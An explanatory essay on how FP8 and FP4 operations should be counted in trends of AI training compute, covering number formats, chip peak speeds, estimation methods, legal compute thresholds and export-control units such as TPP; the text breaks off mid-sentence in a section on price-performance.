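# How to count FP8 and FP4 operations in trends of AI training compute

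## Number formats, chip speeds and the two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a machine-learning model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for quantities with a fractional part. Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because outsiders can often estimate it from a few facts about a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives much the same reasons for using training compute in regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

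A count of operations leaves out their precision. This mattered little for the large models of the early 2020s, because most developers trained in the same 16-bit format. But newer chips are much faster with shorter numbers. NVIDIA's recent GB300 chip has a peak speed six times as high for 4-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and developers have begun to train with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers to get some of that speed. Anyone plotting a trend across training runs or computing clusters therefore has to decide whether to count all operations equally, convert them according to the hardware's precision, or weight them by how much they contribute to the model.

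### What a floating-point number can hold

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits set the power of two, and the number of them determines the range of sizes the format covers. The remaining bits, called the mantissa, hold the digits after the leading 1, and the number of them determines how finely the format divides the space between one power of two and the next. *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell*, a set of slides by Wehrstedt, a researcher at Meta, describes format design as a trade-off between range and precision. A name such as E4M3 means that the format has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

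| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Steps per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 8,388,608 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

BF16 has the same range as the 32-bit format but far less precision. Its designers chose that balance after problems with FP16, an earlier 16-bit format with five exponent bits. In FP16, large values overflowed to infinity, which stops a run, and small gradients (the values used to adjust the model during training) rounded to zero. Wehrstedt concludes that training tolerates noise in the last digits quite well but needs range.

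An 8-bit format cannot offer both wide range and high precision. E4M3 has full precision only for magnitudes from about 0.016 to 448. FP4's sixteen bit patterns encode ±0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. The maximum of 6 is 2², from the largest exponent, times a mantissa of 1.5.

E2M1 has so few values that rounding is coarse. *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, a November 2026 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of storing 3.2 when the nearest available values are 3 and 4. This is the case in E2M1, so 3.2 rounds to 3, an error of about 6%. The largest error between 1 and 6 is 20%, for instance when 5 rounds to 4 or 6. In BF16, the error is at most about 0.4% within the format's normal range.

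### Block scaling

Most weights and gradients in a neural network are much smaller than 0.5, and plain FP4 would round nearly all of them to zero. To prevent this, each small block of numbers is stored with a shared multiplier, called a scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, dividing the whole block by 0.005 raises that number to 6, the top of the FP4 range. A neighbour of 0.011 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and becomes 0.010 when the chip multiplies by 0.005. A neighbour of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Blocks are kept short because one outlier reduces the precision of the small values that share its scale.

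Two families of block-scaled formats matter for training. The microscaling (MX) formats, an open standard, share one 8-bit scale among 32 numbers, and the scale must be a power of two. MXFP8 and MXFP4 are the 8-bit and 4-bit versions. NVIDIA's own format, NVFP4, shares an 8-bit scale among 16 numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, explains that the NVFP4 scale is an E4M3 number, so it can take values between the powers of two and bring the largest member of each block close to 6. In MXFP4 the scale may have to round up to the next power of two, which can reduce the largest member to about 3 and leave ±4 and ±6 unused. The finer NVFP4 scale covers a smaller range, so NVFP4 adds a second, 32-bit scale for the whole tensor (the full array of numbers).

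The scales take up memory, so a "4-bit" number needs slightly more than 4 bits. Thinking Machines Lab does the sum:

- NVFP4: (4 × 16 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per value
- MXFP8: (8 × 32 + 8) ÷ 32 = 8.25 bits per value

The same calculation gives 4.25 bits per value for MXFP4. NVFP4's tensor-wide scale adds almost nothing because it is shared across so many values.

An "FP4 operation" is named for its 4-bit inputs, and only part of its arithmetic is done in 4 bits. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, read the 4-bit inputs and their scales, multiply the inputs, correct each partial sum by the scales, and add up the results in 32-bit precision. Wehrstedt makes a related point about FP8, which speeds up only the work that passes through the Tensor Cores. A training run in FP8 or FP4 is therefore always a mixed-precision run, with different operations in different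 formats.

### Peak throughput by format

Chip makers publish a peak throughput for each format, which is the most operations per second the chip could perform without any delays. Peaks are given here in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second). These are the peaks for three NVIDIA chips relevant to recent training runs. All are "dense" figures, meaning that the chip multiplies every number it receives.

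| GPU | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP4 relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version) | 0.99 | 1.98 | no FP4 mode | – |
| GB200, per GPU | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 4× |
| GB300, per GPU | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 6× |

*Delta-Matching* (2026), a paper on 8-bit training, states the H100's dense peaks as 989 and 1,979 teraFLOP/s (thousandths of a petaFLOP/s). The GB200 figures are half the sparse figures in an NVIDIA Blackwell datasheet (2026). The GB300 figures follow from NVIDIA's published specification for a rack of 72 GPUs and match the 2.5, 5 and 15 petaFLOP/s in Thinking Machines Lab's post.

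On NVIDIA chips up to the GB200, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. According to Tirumala and Wong (2024), who presented the Blackwell design for NVIDIA, one processing unit completes 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle in BF16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4. For the GB300, NVIDIA raised the FP4 rate by half but left the BF16 and FP8 rates unchanged, so FP4 runs up to six times as fast as BF16 with 3.6 times fewer bits. Chip designers choose the speed ratio between formats, so it can change from one product to the next.

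NVIDIA's specification pages tend to lead with speeds that assume structured sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications when half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA says this doubles the standard rate, but training runs rarely meet the condition. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats the sparse figures as relevant only to inference, the running of a finished model. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, both with an asterisk to show that they assume sparsity. Because 1,979 is also the H100's dense FP8 peak (its peak without sparsity), someone who misses the asterisk will record the dense FP8 speed as the BF16 speed.

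Halving a sparse figure does not always give the dense one. NVIDIA's comparison of its chip generations lists the GB300's FP4 peak as 20 petaFLOP/s sparse and 15 dense, so half the sparse figure would be a third too low. NVIDIA's pages are also inconsistent. The GB300 rack page labels its FP8 figure of 720 petaFLOP/s as sparse, but the page for the DGX GB300, which has the same 72 GPUs, marks the same figure "Without sparsity". Dividing by 72 gives 10 petaFLOP/s per GPU, twice the dense FP8 peak in the generation comparison, so the "Without sparsity" label is almost certainly a mistake. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* compares a dense FP8 figure of 4.5 petaFLOP/s for the older chip with a sparse figure of 10 for the newer one, which makes FP8 speed appear to double when it barely changed.

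Product names cause smaller discrepancies. "GB200" can mean one GPU or a module that joins two GPUs to a CPU, and NVIDIA lists the module at 20 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4, which is also the sparse figure for a single GPU. The B200, the Blackwell chip used in eight-GPU servers, peaks at 2.25 petaFLOP/s in BF16, while a single GB200 GPU reaches 2.5. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* gives two NVFP4 figures, 35 petaFLOP/s for training and 50 for inference.

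### Counting operations: the 6ND rule

One way to estimate the compute of a run is to work out how much arithmetic the model requires. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As it processes a token, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass to find out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because every layer has to compute one gradient for its parameters and another for its inputs. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and for a model with N parameters and D training tokens

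C ≈ 6 × N × D.

In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N is the number of parameters active for a given token. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the result. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the group's database of models, counts them as two, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds.

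The rule is approximate because it leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the rule to a recent model and puts the omission at about 2% of total compute in its pretraining set-up. The Beam figures also exclude recomputation, which means repeating part of the forward pass to save memory. The chips perform these extra operations, but they don't add to what the model learns.

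The formula gives the same count at any precision. NVIDIA's NVFP4 report describes training the same 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mainly in NVFP4 and once in FP8. Both runs come to 6 × 12 billion × 10 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as would a BF16 run of the same size. The formula also doesn't distinguish between precisions mixed within a run. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on 8-bit training with consumer graphics cards, breaks down the operations per token for a 7-billion-parameter model into 39.2 billion in FP8, 3.3 billion in BF16 for the output layer and 0.6 billion in BF16 for attention. These add up to 43.1 billion, close to the 42 billion that the formula gives, but neither total shows that about nine-tenths of the operations are 8-bit.

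### Chips, time, peak and utilisation

The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak throughput × utilisation.

Utilisation corrects for the gap between a chip's peak speed and the speed it achieves. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and not every calculation divides neatly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. In its worked example, iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 2,500 days of work on one V100, an older NVIDIA chip. At the V100's FP16 peak of 125 teraFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI did not state the number format, so Epoch AI inferred FP16 from the date and the fact that a large company had trained the model.

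Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. The European Commission (2025) sets out both approaches in its guidelines on general-purpose models. For many commercial models, only the hardware method is possible, because developers disclose neither N nor D and outsiders may know little more than the size of the cluster and the length of the run. The number format then matters a great deal, because it determines which peak speed goes into the formula.

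For a hypothetical 30-day run on 3,000 GB300s at an assumed utilisation of 40%, the estimate is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the BF16 peak, 1.6 × 10²⁵ using the FP8 peak and 4.7 × 10²⁵ using the FP4 peak. If the developer trained in BF16 at 40% of peak, an analyst who guessed FP8 would be too high by a factor of 2, and one who guessed FP4 by a factor of 6. Either error would put the estimate above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s, the error from confusing formats would be at most a factor of 2. Epoch AI's label for its most reliable estimates, "Confident", allows for an error of a factor of 3 in either direction, so confusing BF16 with FP4 on a GB300 would exceed that margin. The problem predates 4-bit training. MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on one V100 and didn't report the precision, which Epoch AI reckons could shift the compute estimate by a factor of 4.

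Knowing which format a run used is not enough to estimate its compute, because the estimate also depends on which format's peak was used to calculate utilisation. Utilisation is the number of operations a run needs per second, divided by the chip's peak throughput in a stated format. An H100 that does 396 teraFLOP/s of training work has a utilisation of 40% against its BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 20% against its FP8 peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Either percentage gives the right total when multiplied by the peak it was calculated from. If a technical report gives the 40% figure for an FP8 run, an analyst who multiplies it by the FP8 peak will get twice the true compute.

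Developers of low-precision runs often still calculate utilization against the chip's BF16 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 86.3% "bfloat16 model FLOP utilization" for a run whose main matrix multiplications are in MXFP4. On a GB200, that is about 2.16 petaFLOP/s, or 22% of the chip's FP4 peak. The 86.3% measures speed relative to the BF16 peak, not how fully the run used the FP4 circuits, so a sufficiently fast FP4 run could exceed 100%. Hu's numbers also suggest that the usual utilization estimate of 30–50% is a poor guess when applied to an FP4 peak. Assuming 40% of the GB200's FP4 peak would give 4 petaFLOP/s per GPU, nearly twice what Hu achieved with software written specially for speed.

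The denominator of utilization can also reflect the mix of formats, as it does in *LLMQ*. At peak speed, an H100 would take about 19.8 microseconds to do the 39.2 billion FP8 operations in the 7-billion-parameter breakdown, and another 3.9 microseconds to do the 3.9 billion BF16 operations. Dividing all 43.1 billion operations by the combined time gives a blended peak of about 1,815 teraFLOP/s. Keeping a tenth of the work in BF16 thus lowers the attainable speed by 8% from the pure FP8 peak, before any other delay. Using the blended peak gives the fairest measure of how well a mixed run uses its chips, but it requires a breakdown by format that few developers publish.

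The measurement period also matters. For Beam, the report gives 21% of the BF16 peak in steady running but 18% averaged over all executed steps, because the system ran slowly for a while after each restart. An estimate that covers the whole run needs the 18% figure. The report does state the peak it used, 2,250 teraFLOP/s for a version of the B300, which is needed to convert either percentage into operations.

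### Operations performed and capacity installed

Both methods estimate the total number of operations performed in a training run, measured in FLOP. A finished run has a single total under a given counting convention. A cluster's capacity is the rate at which its hardware could perform operations, measured in FLOP/s, and it has a separate value for each number format the chips support. For example, NVIDIA advertises its rack of 72 GB300s at 1.1 exaFLOP/s (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) of dense FP4. The rack's capacity is 0.36 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 0.18 exaFLOP/s in BF16.

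A change of number format affects recorded cluster capacity and training compute differently. If analysts switch from BF16 to FP4 peaks when they describe clusters of GB300s, the recorded capacity rises sixfold without any additional training. If a developer switches a training run from BF16 to FP4, the operations per token stay the same. The total FLOP rises only if the developer uses the time saved for a larger model or more data; otherwise, the run finishes sooner. The possible increase depends on the speedup achieved in practice, which may be well below the ratio between the peaks.

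## The case for counting every operation the same

The simplest way to handle number formats in a compute trend is to ignore them and count each multiplication as one operation, whether the chip does it in BF16, FP8 or FP4. Most published estimates of training compute follow this rule, and the European Commission has adopted it for the AI Act.

### Who uses the rule

The convention of counting every operation the same is older than 8-bit training. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis of well-known models, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation at any precision, and acknowledged that this made "FLOP" not quite the right word. It tracked total compute per model rather than the capacity of the biggest data centre because it expected that total to correlate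 best with how powerful the best models were.

Epoch AI does the same in its database of more than 3,700 models. It applies no multiplier for the possibility that operations are worth more in one format than in another. Its examples are FP16, FP32 and BF16, but it makes no exception for shorter formats. Epoch AI records the number format separately, so users can adjust for precision themselves without changing the underlying count. A language model sorts the entries by format, with an error rate of 4% on a test set of 192 models.

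The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends in its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that developers count every numerical operation the same, because "the primary driver of capabilities is the total number of operations". The Forum acknowledges that the computational workload behind an operation may differ with precision, but claims that operations in different formats contribute about equally to the model.

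### What the legal thresholds say about precision

Several legal thresholds are set in operations, and none of them weights operations by number format. California Senate Bill 53 (2025), which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, applies above 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in US Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

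| Instrument | Threshold | Treatment of number format | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10²⁵ operations per model | Floating-point operations; no format named | In force |
| Commission guidelines on the Act | Same threshold | All operations equal at any precision | Non-binding, but the basis for enforcement |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations per model | Integer or floating-point; no format named | Enacted September 2025 |
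| US order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations per model | Integer or floating-point; no format named | Rescinded |
| US order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Integer or floating-point; no format named | Rescinded |

The US order uses the word "precision" only in defining a floating-point number as an integer "of fixed precision" scaled by an exponent. Any number of bits satisfies that definition, so an FP4 multiplication counts as a floating-point operation just as an FP32 one does. Article 3(67) of the AI Act has nearly the same definition. A developer who trained with 8-bit or 4-bit integers could perhaps argue that those operations fall outside the AI Act, which mentions only floating-point ones. California's wording rules out that argument because it includes integer operations.

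For a time it was unclear how regulators would read these texts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed the treatment of quantization (the use of shorter number formats) among the unsettled questions about measuring training compute, though it pointed to the Forum's brief for some recommendations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) found only two public sets of guidelines for compute accounting, the Forum's brief and a draft from the Commission.

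In the final version of its guidelines, dated 18 July 2025, the European Commission asks for "all operations" to be "counted equally, independently of floating-point precision", whatever method a developer uses. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission will enforce it on this basis and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. This settles the matter for most practical purposes in the EU, but it does little to answer the scientific question, because the Commission gives no reason for its choice and cites no evidence on how low-precision training affects models.

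Equal counting also doesn't determine which precision to use when applying the US order's capacity threshold for clusters. Companies had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Reaching that maximum would take 40,000 GB300s in BF16, 20,000 in FP8 or about 6,700 in FP4.

For one purpose, the US government has since adopted a threshold that does not depend on the precision of operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 identifies frontier models by their cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmarking process. Officials can apply such a threshold only once there is a model to test.

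### What a discount would do near a threshold

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule the run takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold in any format. Now suppose that regulators weighted each operation by its number of bits, so that an 8-bit operation counted as half a BF16 operation and a 4-bit one as a quarter. If the developer did nine-tenths of the operations in FP8 and the rest in BF16, the weighted total would be

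(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) × 1.8 × 10²⁵ = 9.9 × 10²⁴.

The run would now be just under the threshold. With FP4 instead of FP8, the total would be about 5.9 × 10²⁴. The model would have the same number of parameters and the same training data, though the result might be slightly worse. The 45% discount for FP8 is also larger than the 30% error the Commission tolerates in developers' estimates.

A developer has good reason to care whether its model exceeds the threshold, because if it does, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Many developers want to use FP8 or FP4 anyway because they are faster, so if those operations counted for less, these developers would also get lighter regulation.

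Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP illustrates how many models a discount could affect. Of the 33 models listed, 25 have a numerical estimate. Nine of those lie between 1.0 and 1.8 × 10²⁵, so halving the count would put all nine below the threshold. Dividing by four would put 19 below it. This is only an illustration, because the list doesn't give the models' number formats and many of these developers probably trained in BF16. But it suggests that a bit-width discount would greatly narrow the scope of the law if most developers moved to 4-bit training.

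Developers can already get a capable model while staying under a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI at the point of use, lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model runs. All of these require the developer to build or use the model differently, whereas a precision discount would add a method that requires only a change in how the chips do the arithmetic. Casper and colleagues don't discuss number formats, but they warn that developers can find creative ways to game narrow accounting rules, and a discount would be easy to exploit.

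If low-precision hardware makes the threshold outdated, regulators can change the threshold without changing how operations are counted. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews for this purpose. Under the current rule, a developer whose low-precision run produced a weak model can also notify the Commission and present benchmark results as evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, though the developer bears the burden of proof.

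### Information and continuity

An unweighted count needs only N and D, which the developer knows before the run begins. This matters for the AI Act because the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before they start a large pretraining run. With a precision weight, they would also have to predict how many operations they would do in each format, and revise the estimate if they changed format partway through. Outsiders estimating the run's compute would need the same breakdown by format.

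*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds partly on the grounds that regulators can measure compute early and outsiders can verify it. Similarly, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, and to consider how simple the definition is to apply and whether people outside the company can check the result. Weighting operations by precision would make the definition harder to apply and the result harder to check.

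This advantage is smaller for closed models, where N and D are secret and analysts have to use the hardware method. The Commission's hardware formula uses the chip's "peak theoretical performance" without naming a format, though its worked example for the H100 uses the dense BF16 peak. With equal counting, analysts don't have to weight operations by format, but they may still need to know the format to work out how many operations there were.

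For some models, even the hardware details are missing. Epoch AI, for instance, estimated the compute of Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. This method gives the number of operations but not their precision, so there would be no basis for weighting them.

The other main argument is continuity. Epoch AI notes that developers typically trained in FP32 before 2019. They later moved to FP16 and BF16, and analysts kept counting operations the same way. Discounting FP8 and FP4 now without adjusting for the earlier change would break the series at an arbitrary point. Weighting all operations by bit width would avoid the break but require revising the old estimates. An FP32 operation would count as two BF16 operations, so OpenAI's figure for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model, would double from about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ to 9.3 × 10¹⁷. A millionfold increase in operations between an FP32 run and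 an FP4 run would become a 125,000-fold increase. Analysts would also have to assign formats to hundreds of old models whose developers never reported them.

I think continuity is a better argument for keeping the unit than for trusting the extrapolation.

Some of the past growth in training compute came from shorter number formats. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) dates the move to 16-bit training to 2016, to 8-bit to 2022 and to 4-bit to 2025. Anyone who extends the trend line implicitly assumes that something will keep contributing this growth. Shorter formats can't do so for long, since only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1.

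### Does the number of operations drive capability?

The Forum's reason for equal counting is an empirical claim that is true only if low precision does little damage to the model. If an FP4 run ends with a noticeably higher loss than a BF16 run of the same size, the two runs have the same operation count but produce models with different capabilities.

The Forum's brief is also not entirely consistent. The Forum tells developers to leave out recomputation because it doesn't make the model more capable. By the same logic, an FP4 operation that contributes less than a BF16 one should count for less. The Forum could reply that recomputation contributes nothing, whereas the loss from low precision is small and hard to measure. That defence is reasonable, but it rests on practicality and the size of the loss.

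Even a small loss gap can matter. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report by the AI company Magic on its training methods, increasing training compute about tenfold, from roughly 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, reduced loss by 4% on private code, 6% on recent research papers and 9% on mathematical reasoning. If the loss fell steadily over that range, a 1% higher loss is equivalent to using 1.3 to 1.8 times less compute. A low-precision run with a 1% loss gap would then be worth only about 57% to 79% of its operation count. Equal counting is accurate to within a few per cent only if the gap is around a tenth of a per cent.

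Differences between developers are much larger than this. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer operations by changing the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. This gap makes it hard to argue that the number of operations is the main driver of capability, at least across developers with different methods. It also weakens the case for a precision discount, since correcting for number format would leave nearly all of the gap.

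Operation count tracks capability more closely among models of similar efficiency. Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores for models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Capability and operation count are therefore correlated, but so loosely that benchmark scores would seldom show whether an 8-bit operation should have a weight of one or one half.

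### More operations without more chips

A rising count can also mislead people who take it as a sign of rising investment. The hypothetical 30-day run on 3,000 GB300s performs 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16. If FP4 made the training twice as fast in practice and the developer used the time saved to train on more data, the count would rise to 1.6 × 10²⁵ and cross the AI Act's threshold, even though the run would use the same chips for the same number of days.

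Whether this is a flaw depends on what the trend line is for. The model has processed twice as much data, so the increase is real for someone interested in capabilities, apart from any loss of quality. Someone who wants to know how fast developers are buying chips or spending money would be wrong to infer a doubling. OpenAI attributed the growth it found in 2018 mainly to developers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. An analyst can't apply that explanation to a period when number formats are changing without checking how much of the growth came from the formats.

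Reporting cost and chip numbers alongside operations is the remedy that fits best with equal counting. Casper and colleagues recommend separate regulatory thresholds for cost and compute, and itemised reports on each stage of development. If those reports included the number format, an analyst could tell whether a rise in operations came from a larger cluster or a faster format, while still keeping a single, unweighted count.

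## The case for converting operations to a common hardware precision

Analysts can convert operations to a common unit instead of counting them all equally. Most who do so are measuring the capacity of a chip or a stock of chips, and equal counting doesn't determine which format's peak speed to use. Some analysts multiply each format's peak speed by the format's bit width. Others compare all chips in one reference format, such as FP8 or BF16.

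### Total Processing Performance

The bit-width method comes from US export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted advanced chips using a measure that the law firm Baker McKenzie gives as "bits x TOPS", where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced that measure with Total Processing Performance (TPP). The rule defines TPP as "2 × 'MacTOPS' × 'bit length of the operation'", summed over all the processing units on the chip.

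MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts each step as two operations, as datasheets do, so TPP is the advertised peak in teraFLOP/s times the number of bits. An H100 does 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its FP8 speed gives the same TPP because FP8 operations have half as many bits and run twice as fast.

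TPP uses the bit length of the longer input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one counts as an 8-bit operation. The 32-bit addition that follows doesn't affect the score. TPP is calculated only from dense speeds, and if a chip has different TPPs in different formats, the highest one applies.

Export controls need one limit that works for chips with different formats. Under the text republished in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the strictest controls apply to any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that limit with 300 teraFLOP/s in a 16-bit format or 600 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit one. If the limit applied only to 16-bit speed, a designer could stay under it while making the 8-bit circuits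 as fast as possible. A limit on raw operations per second would treat a chip that does 4,800 trillion 4-bit operations per second the same as one that does 4,800 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

US officials have kept using the unit. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened the way for some exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. These include the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but not the GB200, which has a TPP of 40,000. A US tariff on semiconductors also uses TPP. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, one of the tariff's bands covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 that also exceed a minimum memory bandwidth.

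Epoch AI uses TPP in its database of AI hardware and, like the export rule, takes the highest value across formats. The A100, NVIDIA's predecessor to the H100, has a TPP of about 5,000.

### Choosing a reference format

The usual unit for the second method is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak speed divided by an H100's. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines it by peak dense 8-bit operations per second and uses it to add up the chips sold by NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

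The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report on export policy, gives a reason for preferring 8-bit precision: rating the newest chips by their FP4 speed would exaggerate their lead over older ones. When the report came out in December 2025, leading developers used FP8 more than FP4 even on chips that supported both, and most training probably didn't use FP4 at all. Older chips can also get part of the benefit of FP4 when running a finished model by storing its weights in 4 bits and doing the arithmetic in 8.

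*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses 16-bit speed instead. Three NVIDIA chips, the V100, A100 and H100, dominate its trend from 2019 to 2025. All three have fast 16-bit circuits, but the V100 has no fast 8-bit mode, so 16-bit speed suits a comparison across the whole period. Using 16-bit speed also fits how developers used the machines, since training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats during those years and only partly on to 8-bit.

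### What a new format does to each unit

The main argument for a common unit is that a chip shouldn't appear to improve just because its maker added a narrower format. Suppose NVIDIA had given the H100 an FP4 mode at twice its FP8 speed and changed nothing else. The chip's highest advertised peak would have doubled, from 1.98 to 3.96 petaFLOP/s, but training in BF16 or FP8 would have been no faster. Its TPP would have stayed at 15,800, and it would still have counted as one H100-equivalent.

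The GB200's fastest format is FP4, at 10 petaFLOP/s, which is about five times the H100's FP8 peak. But the GB200 is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in either BF16 or FP8, and its TPP is also 2.5 times as high. Comparing the headline figures therefore doubles the apparent improvement, because the two figures use different formats. The same error would inflate estimates of how much computing capacity a company has and how much it gets for its money.

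The table compares these units for four NVIDIA chips. The last column divides the GB300's figure by the V100's.

| Unit of capacity | V100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 ÷ V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in fastest format (petaFLOP/s) | 0.125 | 1.98 | 10 | 15 | 120 |
| TPP | 2,000 | 15,800 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 30 |
| TPP, ignoring FP4 | 2,000 | 15,800 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20 |
| H100-equivalents, 8-bit or wider | 0.06 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40 |
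| H100-equivalents, 16-bit | 0.13 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20 |

All the units give the same increase from the H100 to the GB200 because both chips double their speed each time the number of bits halves. The GB300 breaks this pattern, since only its FP4 speed rose. Its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 in FP4 but 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 in FP8. That is 3.8 times the H100's TPP if FP4 counts and 2.5 times if it doesn't. From the GB200 to the GB300, TPP rises by 50%, while speed measured in 8-bit or 16-bit units doesn't change.

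Both answers are defensible, because the extra FP4 circuits may help a developer who can train in FP4 but don't help one who trains in FP8. TPP reflects the new chip's best case, so it is a reasonable upper limit, while an 8-bit unit is closer to what existing training software would gain.

Multiplying by bit width thus removes the effect of a new format only when speed rises by the same factor as the bit width falls. Earlier changes of format didn't meet that condition either. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores was about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the bits accounts for a factor of two, so TPP would have risen about fivefold. That increase came from a better circuit design that happened to arrive with a shorter format, and it would be odd for a measure of capacity to exclude it.

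The 8-bit unit has a different weakness, shown in the last column. Epoch AI defines the unit as a chip's highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more, so that chips without a fast 8-bit mode still get a rating. The V100 is therefore rated at its FP16 speed and the GB300 at its FP8 speed, which gives an increase of 40 times, although the GB300 is only 20 times as fast when both work in 16-bit. This makes no difference for chips from the H100 onwards, but it doubles the apparent growth on a trend line that goes back to 2019. For such a trend line, a strict 16-bit unit like the one Pilz and colleagues use is safer.

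### Price-performance with and without FP4

Epoch AI's 2026 study of price-performance shows how much the treatment of FP4 can matter in practice. It covers 24 chips, from the A100 to the GB300, and asks how much peak capacity buyers got for each dollar they spent on AI chips. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated

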